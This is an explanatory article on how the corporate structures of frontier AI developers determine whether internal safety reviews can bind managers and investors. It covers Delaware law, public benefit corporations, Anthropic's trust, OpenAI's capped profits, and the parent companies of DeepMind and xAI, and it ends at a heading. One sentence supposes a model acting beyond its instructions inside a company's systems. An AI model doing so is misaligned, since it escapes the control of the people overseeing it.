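# Corporate structure of frontier AI developers: subsidiaries, outside investors and capped-profit arms

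## What has to be true for a safety review to bind

Frontier AI developers train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The main ones at the end of 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some have corporate structures that are rare elsewhere in business. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI belongs to SpaceX, and founders hold the controlling votes in both parent companies.

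OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their structures partly because they worried about financial pressure. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and the outside investors who pay for much of it may want the model released sooner than is safe. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped design a structure to shield the work from bad market incentives. Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, wanted to develop AI without cutting corners for profit.

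A safety review is a developer's own assessment of a model's risks before it trains the model further, uses it internally or releases it. The reviewers might find, for instance, that a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The company may still want to go on scaling, which means moving to a more capable model, by a larger or longer training run or by wider use. A review is binding if its adverse finding stops or changes that next step even when managers or investors would rather go on. Whether a review can do this depends heavily on who may give orders to whom, and company law settles much of that.

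### Who decides in a company

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the corporation's business or directs how others manage it, unless the charter (the company's founding document, formally called the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. The power over management belongs to the board, "not the stockholders", according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*.

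Shareholders elect the board's directors, by default for one-year terms, as *Roven v. Cotter*, a decision of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, explains. The holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director with or without cause. Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 case in which the Court of Chancery repeated that rule and struck down a bylaw (an internal company rule) that would have shrunk the board. The board chooses the chief executive, directly or by a procedure in the bylaws, and can dismiss that person. The chief executive and other managers hire staff and run the work. That work includes training models, because nothing in Delaware's general company law requires a board vote before a training run starts.

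People near the top of this chain can therefore influence the bottom only indirectly. Anthropic's trust, for example, can elect and remove directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* A trustee alarmed by a safety finding would have to persuade or replace those directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive, and the company could release the model before they finished.

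A board can shorten the chain by giving a safety committee the power to halt a training run. Delaware law allows a committee of directors to exercise nearly all of the board's authority, except for changing the bylaws or approving matters on which shareholders must vote. A board could also set up a safety committee that only gives advice, and an outsider who knows only the committee's name cannot tell which kind it is.

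The law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This makes sense for most business, since no director can check everything. For safety reviews, it means that a board may know only what managers tell it, and that a director who trusted a softened summary probably did nothing legally wrong.

### Shares with different votes

Shareholders' voting power does not have to match their financial stake. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a corporation may issue several share classes with full, limited or no voting power and different claims on profit. The charter may also give one class the right to elect particular directors. In *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023), the Court of Chancery wrote that insiders whose company issues non-voting shares can keep control "regardless of the level of economic ownership".

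Anthropic has gone far in separating control from profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing that November, the shares that elect a majority of the board carry no claim on profits, and neither does the single share that gives the founders their 50.1% vote. Ordinary investors hold the economic stake and get one vote per share.

Two provisions of the Delaware Code protect a special class of stock once it exists. If the charter lets the class elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. The class must also approve any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. A founder with most of the ordinary votes therefore cannot vote the class out of existence unless the charter already provides a way to do so.

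### Whom directors serve

A director has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to use their power for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose. In a conventional Delaware corporation, the beneficiaries are the shareholders. Directors may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so advances shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

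Despite its duty to shareholders, the board of a conventional company could hold back a dangerous model by pointing to the risk of lawsuits, lost customers or angry regulators. Courts presume that informed directors without a conflict of interest exercised proper business judgment. The board would be in more trouble if it announced that it was giving up shareholders' money purely for humanity's sake.

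A nonprofit has no shareholders or anyone else with an owner's claim on its surplus, and its directors serve a stated purpose. It can still be the parent of a for-profit subsidiary, meaning that it controls the company, usually through enough votes to choose its board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, is the parent of OpenAI Group PBC. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports that the foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. A parent that dislikes a subsidiary's decision can replace the board that made it, which can strengthen or undo a safety review, depending on what the parent wants.

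### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form that Delaware created in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter.

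The statute sets no weights or order of priority for this balance. Under its safe harbour, directors are treated as having done their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That last condition is very easy to meet. Directors also owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the stated benefit.

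No court had said what this means in practice until 29 July 2026, when the first ruling on the duties of PBC directors came in a case unrelated to AI. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two of its lenders offered a rescue deal that would let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 funding round, and raise their holding from about 25% to about 85%. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, and other shareholders sued.

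Directors who sell control of a conventional corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule cannot apply to a PBC, because its directors must balance three interests. He dismissed the claims under the safe harbour. Cooley explains that the plaintiffs had challenged only the search for a better price and had never alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two interests. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a PBC board acting on an informed, disinterested and rational basis should have "significant protection and flexibility".

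With that flexibility, a PBC board looks well protected against its shareholders if it delays a profitable AI model because of a safety finding, and about as well protected if it weighs the finding against revenue and releases the model anyway. This extrapolates from one trial judge's ruling on a rescue financing, but it follows closely from the wording of the safe harbour. The PBC form lets directors heed a safety review but does not oblige them to. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how the board strikes that balance. A company can also leave the form fairly easily, because in 2020 Delaware dropped the supermajority vote it used to require for converting into or out of PBC status.

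### Three moments at which a review can happen

The earliest time for a safety review is before a training run starts, or before it continues past an agreed point. At the start there is no model to test, so reviewers have to forecast from earlier models. Later they can forecast from intermediate versions saved during the run. The evidence is weak, and stopping leaves very expensive computers idle until there is other work for them.

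The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff may use a working model to write software or run experiments, long before any customer sees it. Outsiders usually won't know the model exists, but it could already do damage if someone steals it or if it acts beyond its instructions inside the company's systems.

The last moment for a review is before release. Reviewers then have the finished model and the best evidence they will get, but the developer has already spent the money and customers may be waiting. How serious a mistake is depends on the kind of release, since a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose files it has published for anyone to copy.

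If a developer's safety rules cover only release, managers remain free to train a model that failed its review and to use it in-house for months. Much of the public argument is about release. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, while the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. He also quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who had seen no "explicit mandate" in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to the board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did speak about training as well when the company listed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, but he is the person a binding review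 would have to restrain.

### Four tests of a binding review

Suppose an evaluation team finds, halfway through a training run, that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. The team recommends a halt, but the managers want to finish the run. The recommendation binds the managers only if four things are true.

A safety review can bind only if it comes before the step it covers. If the company's rules require a report only at release, the training run will be over before anyone has to read one. A review that starts on time but ends after the launch date also comes too late.

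The reviewer, or someone who heeds the reviewer, must also have the power to stop the step. Evaluation teams rarely have that power. The chief executive and the board do, but their formal authority makes little difference if they never hear of the finding or habitually disregard it.

A safety review binds only if the people it restrains cannot easily remove the reviewer or rewrite the rule. Some reviewers and rules are much better protected than others. A manager can reassign an employee, and a board can dissolve its own committee. A developer can usually amend its own safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and what must follow from the results. Removing a director takes a shareholder vote, and a director elected by a special class of shares is safer still. Rules in the charter are the hardest to change, though even these can sometimes be changed without the consent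 of the people they empower. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes an original design in which a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Directors can be easy to remove in practice even where the formal rules make it hard. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Within days, pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff had brought him back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so investors did not override a safety finding. It is still the clearest case of directors at a frontier developer losing their seats after using the board's main power.

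Finally, someone outside the company must be able to see a breach and act on it, or compliance depends on the good faith of insiders. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication. News of a breach also has to reach someone with the power to stop it, such as a regulator, because a journalist who learns of it may have no means of doing so.

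If a review fails even one of the four tests, the step it covers can usually go ahead anyway. The results can differ between training, internal use and release. A developer might have a binding review before release and nothing comparable before training. A review that passes all four tests is binding but not necessarily good. It will never stop anything if the developer sets its danger thresholds so high that no model crosses them.

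### What people expect of these structures

One hope is that a special corporate structure can keep safety decisions out of investors' hands. Morley and colleagues, who helped design Anthropic's trust as its outside lawyers, describe a legal structure that would commit the company to safety while still letting it earn profits for investors. Anthropic also warned investors about this in its filing, telling them to expect decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investor who bought after reading that warning would have a weak complaint if Anthropic later delayed a model.

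Maroussia Lévesque, a law scholar at Queen's University, expects the opposite. Her paper *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) argues that the leading companies differ in legal form but "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", because training and running AI systems needs ever more capital. Her natural example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, became a hybrid that capped its investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation. The hopeful side has also conceded part of her premise. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads commercially.

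Anthropic's listing counts against the simplest version of her argument. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), by selling shares that carry little say over how it is run. Evidently investors will sometimes provide capital without getting control. But they can still sell their shares, and a falling share price hurts employees who hold stock. The company also has to pay its suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is hard to pay for without new models to sell.

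Other critics grant that the structures may hold off investors but ask who gains from that freedom. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving Anthropic's founders largely in charge indefinitely, able to overrule the trust if employees side with them. This objection seems harder to answer. Shielding managers from investors reduces the pressure to go ahead, but it also weakens investors who might have told them to stop. If the founders want the next training run, protecting them from shareholders does not make a safety review bind.

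### The main developers in December 2026

Founder control is common among these companies, whatever their legal form. xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). SpaceX went public in June, and the listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times.

| Developer | Legal form | Controlling party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC, subsidiary of a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation |
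| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed on the stock market | Long-Term Benefit Trust (elects most directors) and the co-founders' Founder LLC (50.1% of general shareholder votes) |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a conventional listed corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through their Alphabet votes |
| Meta | Conventional listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed corporation | Elon Musk |
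| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Liang Wenfeng, its founder |

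## When the AI developer is part of a larger company

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab all belong to larger companies, so people outside the lab can overrule its managers. The first step in identifying those people is to establish which legal entity trains the model. The lab may be a subsidiary, which has its own directors, accounts and contracts, or a division, which is a named part of the parent company headed by an employee.

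### From the model to the person in control

Company registers hold information about subsidiaries. DeepMind Technologies Limited, for example, is a British company that filed accounts for 2021 (DeepMind, 2022). Its work includes research and development for other companies in Alphabet's group. Accounts like these list the directors, but they don't show who could halt a training run. In a large group, one company may employ the researchers while another owns the computers and a third sells the product.

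A parent's stock market filings show how the AI developer fits into the larger company. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its listing, "we" and "our" cover SpaceX and all its consolidated subsidiaries, and the accounts include xAI's results. Such filings usually also list the shareholders with the most votes.

From there, one can trace control upwards by checking who elects the board at each level and who can remove its members, until reaching a person whom nobody else can remove. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, works under Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which depends on the votes of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, against one for an ordinary Class A share, which gives them slightly more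 than half of all votes between them. Neither has a majority alone, so a founder who wanted to overrule the board would need the support of the other or of a great many ordinary shareholders.

At Meta and SpaceX, the person who could overrule the managers is also the most senior manager. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and he holds roughly 60% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk combines the same roles at SpaceX.

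### What a parent can do to the unit

Directors of a wholly owned subsidiary lack most of the legal protection they would need to defend a safety review against the parent. Directors normally owe their duties to the subsidiary, but in *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. British law frames the duty differently, but there too a shareholder with most of the votes can remove a director. The head of a division has even less protection, because the parent can reassign that person.

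A parent company can influence its AI unit through the budget without replacing anyone. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, while the Starlink satellite internet business brought in nearly 70% of the company's 2025 revenue. A unit that loses this much cannot begin a large training run that its parent refuses to fund. The parent can also put the unit's computers to another use. In May 2026, xAI's website announced a deal that gave its competitor Anthropic access to Colossus 1, one of xAI's supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026).

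A parent can also merge the unit with another part of the group. This can matter even if nobody loses a job, because a safety team that used to report to the head of a small lab may then report to someone who also has a product to deliver.

Finally, the parent company decides who can use the model and on what terms. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes one such decision. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept contracts for "all lawful use" of their models. In February 2026 he organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose any deal that crossed certain limits on military use. About 250 employees of Google DeepMind and Google's research arm signed it. Turner also sent Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms,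 which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. About two months after the petition, Google signed a deal that, in Turner's reading, had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Turner's case shows that Google could decide who gets DeepMind's models over the written objections of many of the people who build them. The case concerns a customer, so it doesn't show how Google would treat a finding that a model is dangerous. Turner left over the deal and is not neutral, and he says readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

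### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's talks with Facebook had ended in 2013.

When Google bought DeepMind, it promised to set up an ethics board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the Oxford Martin School that this offer was a strong reason for choosing Google over other potential buyers. He had not seen the negotiations in detail, but to his knowledge Google had not simply made the highest bid. The founders therefore had bargaining power before the sale, and they seem to have accepted less money in return for the promise.

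A contract apparently backed the promise. 9to5Google, relaying a report in *1843* magazine, describes an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that the two companies signed in the year before the purchase. The agreement would have stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and would have given an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The magazine's source was one unnamed person familiar with the deal. All three founders were rumoured to be on the board, but the companies did not disclose its members.

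If the description is right, the agreement would in principle be a strong safeguard, because it would put the most dangerous technology outside the owner's control, but it has two weaknesses. First, the board's power covered AGI, so management kept control of ordinary training runs and releases until somebody decided that a system was AGI. Second, once Google owned DeepMind, the subsidiary would have had to enforce the agreement against its own parent, which could replace any directors who tried. A contract can avoid this second problem by giving an outsider the right to sue, but nobody has publicly identified such an outsider here.

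DeepMind's founders later negotiated with Google over several years for a separate legal status. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists a partial spinout and a nonprofit-style legal structure among the options that DeepMind's leaders proposed.

A partial spinout would have moved some of DeepMind's shares from Google to new shareholders. If that had left Google with less than half of the votes, it could no longer have chosen the board alone, and DeepMind's directors could have supported a safety review that Google disliked. But the new shareholders might have wanted profits just as much as Google did. DeepMind would also have needed either their money or a long contract with Google to pay for its computers.

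The nonprofit-style structure went further, since DeepMind's directors could have served a stated purpose instead of Alphabet's shareholders. The founders reportedly reasoned that no single corporation should control AI this powerful. Google might have remained a funder or customer, but it would have given up most of what it bought in 2014, including the right to replace the people in charge.

Google refused and called off the talks in late April 2021, after telling DeepMind that the proposed structure made no sense given how much money Google had put in. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* adds that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted a commercial return. The founders had little leverage by then. They could argue or resign, but they could not convert the company because Google owned its shares.

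Instead of becoming independent, DeepMind had its work reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, according to Singh. This is close to the opposite of what the founders had asked for, because the reviewers depend on the company that wants to use the work, though they may give good advice and probably know the products well. Both of these articles relay the same *Wall Street Journal* story by Parmy Olson, so they don't confirm each other. DeepMind did remain part of Alphabet, so the outcome is much more certain than the details of the talks.

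In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The merger made a separation much harder. DeepMind had been a research company that could conceivably have been spun out, but the merged unit builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also helps lead Gemini.

The merger had an advantage as well as drawbacks for people who cared about safety at DeepMind. Before 2023, Google Brain could train large models outside Hassabis's control, so an independent DeepMind could have stopped only its own work. Hassabis now runs both groups. If he acts on a safety finding, his decision covers far more of Google's frontier research than it would have in 2021. But Pichai can replace him, and either of the structures the founders proposed would have given him more protection.

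Google DeepMind still describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Lévesque notes that OpenAI and Anthropic use very similar language, but that Alphabet, its parent company, is a traditional for-profit corporation, unlike them.

### How xAI ended up inside SpaceX

xAI started with the kind of legal commitment that DeepMind never obtained. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC, with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an outsider to assess each year whether xAI was keeping this commitment, and required xAI to publish a report on its public impact.

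xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, after little more than a year, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites CNBC, which found the change in state records and reported it in 2025. Benefit status would not have made a safety review binding, but without it outsiders could no longer count on a yearly report. The episode also shows that the status gives little protection when the controlling owner no longer wants it.

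Musk then merged xAI with two of his other companies. On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) puts at $33 billion. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) describes that deal as uniting Musk's AI and space ambitions. SpaceX's prospectus gives the same dates and classes both mergers as transactions between "entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

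The second deal was to make xAI a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, according to Michael West Media's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk looks to unify ambitions*. xAI may since have lost even that degree of separateness, as Musk said on 6 May 2026 that it would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, a name for SpaceX's AI products. Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means* treats this as restructuring ahead of the stock market listing. xAI took the new name in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

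However, dissolving a company takes a legal filing, and neither Musk's post nor the rebranding shows that one was made. If the subsidiary still exists, it has directors whom SpaceX can replace. If it doesn't, the AI lab is a division of SpaceX and has no directors of its own. The practical difference is small, because Musk controls SpaceX either way.

### Musk's votes after the listing

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 and raised about $75 billion. KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) reports that Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes, but this matches his share before the company sold new stock. SpaceX calculated that he would hold 82.4% after the listing, or 82.3% if the banks managing the sale used their full option to buy more shares.

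In addition to that majority, Musk's control rests on the rights attached to SpaceX's Class B shares. These carry ten votes each, and he held 93.6% of them before the listing, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Class B holders, voting as a separate class, elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which would be five seats on a board of nine. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so his removal would depend almost entirely on his own votes.

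The other directors could still argue with Musk, but he can elect all of them because he also has most of the combined votes that fill the remaining seats. These directors include venture capitalists with long ties to SpaceX, the company's finance chief and a Google executive, Donald Harrison. One of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors but exempts companies in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes. SpaceX told investors it would use some of the exemptions open to such companies.

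If a shareholder believes that the directors ignored a serious safety finding and harmed the company, the usual remedy is a derivative suit, in which the shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing these suits. SpaceX chose the maximum, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Shareholders may pool their holdings to reach it. They must also show that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law. An honest but reckless decision to release a model would probably not meet that standard.

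Proposing a rule for shareholders to vote on is similarly difficult. The proposer must have held at least 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has more than 80% of the votes, so he could still defeat the proposal.

Investors' groups dislike such arrangements. Shortly before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wrote to SpaceX and invoked the principle of one vote per share, which it believes keeps a board accountable to all shareholders. This is a strong argument for protecting investors' money, but it applies only partly to AI safety, because shareholders with more power might have restrained a reckless chief executive but might equally have pushed a cautious one to release a model sooner.

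### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta's AI lab has no board or shares of its own. In 2025 Meta gathered its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, former chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Zuckerberg can replace Wang, change the division's budget or put its models into Meta's apps, all as ordinary management decisions. He can also hold a model back, as Meta did in 2026.

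High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade, launched DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early work. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer and runs DeepSeek. According to reports based on Chinese company records, he also controls most of DeepSeek's shares himself, so High-Flyer is closer to a funder than a parent company. With money from his own fund, Liang did not need the venture investors that most young AI companies depend on, so he had no outside shareholders to pressure or restrain him. DeepSeek publishes the files of its main models for anyone to download, so a safety review has to catch problems before release.

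### Who hears about a safety finding

All of these people can act on a safety finding only if it reaches them, and the companies have disclosed little about that. Google's February 2025 safety framework named internal councils at DeepMind and Google as reviewers, Meta's framework of the same month referred to senior decision-makers, and xAI's 2025 framework referred to staff "risk owners". All of them are inside management. It is not publicly known whether the assessment of an individual model must go to Alphabet's board, to Page and Brin, or to the boards of Meta and SpaceX, or who receives such assessments at DeepSeek. Zuckerberg and Musk could demand to see their own companies' assessments as chief executives.

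A duty to inform somebody would matter most at SpaceX, because Musk is the only person with the power to overrule the managers, and he might be busy elsewhere when a test midway through a model's development turns up something alarming. SpaceX warned investors that he does not work there full time, since he also runs Tesla and is involved in other ventures, including the brain-implant company Neuralink.

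### Money from above and a founder's goodwill

There is a fairly strong case for an AI lab having a rich parent company. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising profits, so their labs don't have to persuade new investors every year that the next model is coming soon. If a safety review delayed Gemini by three months, Google DeepMind could still pay its staff, while a young company that depends on its next funding round might not be sure it could do the same.

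SpaceX fits this description less well. It reported a net loss of $4.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and it listed expanding its AI computing infrastructure first among its plans for the money from the listing. The AI unit no longer raises money in its own name, but SpaceX raises money partly on the promise of AI. Even a very profitable parent expects something in return: Google cited its spending on DeepMind as a reason to refuse the lab independence.

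Founder control has a similar advantage. A chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss may be afraid to delay a launch, while Zuckerberg or Musk can let the share price fall and keep his job. Such a founder can also act quickly. Musk could halt a training run with one instruction, whereas a worried trustee at Anthropic would have to work through the directors and the chief executive.

A founder who can stop a model can restart it just as easily, and the power to stop it meets only one of the conditions for a binding review. The same founder can reassign the reviewers, rewrite the safety framework or decide that a finding is not serious enough. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX have no separate body with the legal power to enforce a review's findings. The ethics agreement at DeepMind may have been an attempt to create one, but there is no public sign that it ever restrained Google. Without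 such a body, a safety review at these companies is advice to people who are free to reject it. They may well take the advice, but outsiders have to judge that from the character and record of a few individuals.

Those individuals can also be replaced. Most transfers of SpaceX's Class B shares convert them into ordinary one-vote shares, which concentrates voting power among the remaining Class B holders. SpaceX acknowledges that if Musk gave up enough of his Class B stock, another holder or group could gain the right to elect and remove most of the board. They would not have to agree with Musk about when an AI model is too dangerous to train or release.

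## What a cap on investors' profits does, with OpenAI's as the example

Shareholders in Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX face no limit on what they can earn from a successful AI model. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI was instead a capped-profit company. Its investors could receive only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and any further profit would go to a nonprofit. Investors who gain nothing from profits above the cap might push less hard for them, which would make it easier for the company to act on a safety review. Whether a cap has this effect depends mostly on how high it is compared with what the company might earn.

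### The company OpenAI set up in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, but it claims to have received only about $130 million of that, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission, so it created OpenAI LP.

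In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner runs the business while limited partners put in money and have little say. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP by owning its general partner, OpenAI GP LLC. Investors and employees were limited partners. The papers they signed began with a big purple box warning that OpenAI's duty to its published principles, the OpenAI Charter, came before their financial stake.

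OpenAI also limited its directors' conflicts of interest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay investors or employees.

OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. That round included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, but not Microsoft, according to Fortune (2019).

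By 2023, the structure had more layers. The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI through OpenAI GP LLC, but a holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI Global, LLC, a separate company under the holding company. Neither Microsoft nor the other backers could vote on who ran OpenAI, according to Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023).

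Employees could hold interests through another entity, Aestas, LLC. The first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warns members that the company "may never make a profit". OpenAI could reinvest all of its cash flow in research without owing them anything. This helped protect safety reviews, since OpenAI could delay a model for a year without missing a promised payment. But the protection came from the payment terms, which a company could offer without capping profits.

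### Who was to be paid first

Journalists at Fortune saw documents about Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023, which brought its total to $13 billion. As Fortune (2023) and Kahn (2023), in *Who’s getting the better deal in Microsoft’s $10 billion tie-up*, reported the terms, OpenAI's profits would go out in this order:

1. "First close partners", possibly OpenAI's earliest investors, would get back what they had put in.
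2. Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft would then take 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion.
4. Microsoft's shares would then pass to the nonprofit.

The documents also allowed venture investors buying employees' shares to make up to $150 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Mask Comes Off* quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s description of an exception, under which all the profits would go to the nonprofit if OpenAI invoked an "AGI clause".

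Evidence from a 2026 trial supports the $92 billion figure. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued the company and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court in May 2026, contained the same target, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Accounts differ on whether that sum included the original $13 billion, but either way it is roughly seven or eight times Microsoft's investment, far below the earlier multiple of 100.

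The nonprofit came later in the order of payment than the phrase "capped profit" suggests. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the court that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion before everyone had received their target amounts. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, about 2% of that sum and 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed. Only profits above $275 billion would go to the nonprofit alone.

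The Economist reported in November 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. The Microsoft memo shown at the trial applied the same yearly increase, plus inflation, to the $92 billion. Compounding at 20% a year, a cap doubles in just under four years, and a cap of 100 times rises to about 620 times after ten. If these reports are right, investors who accepted a limit in 2019 would have had a much looser one by the time OpenAI had large profits to share.

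### When a cap changes the better choice

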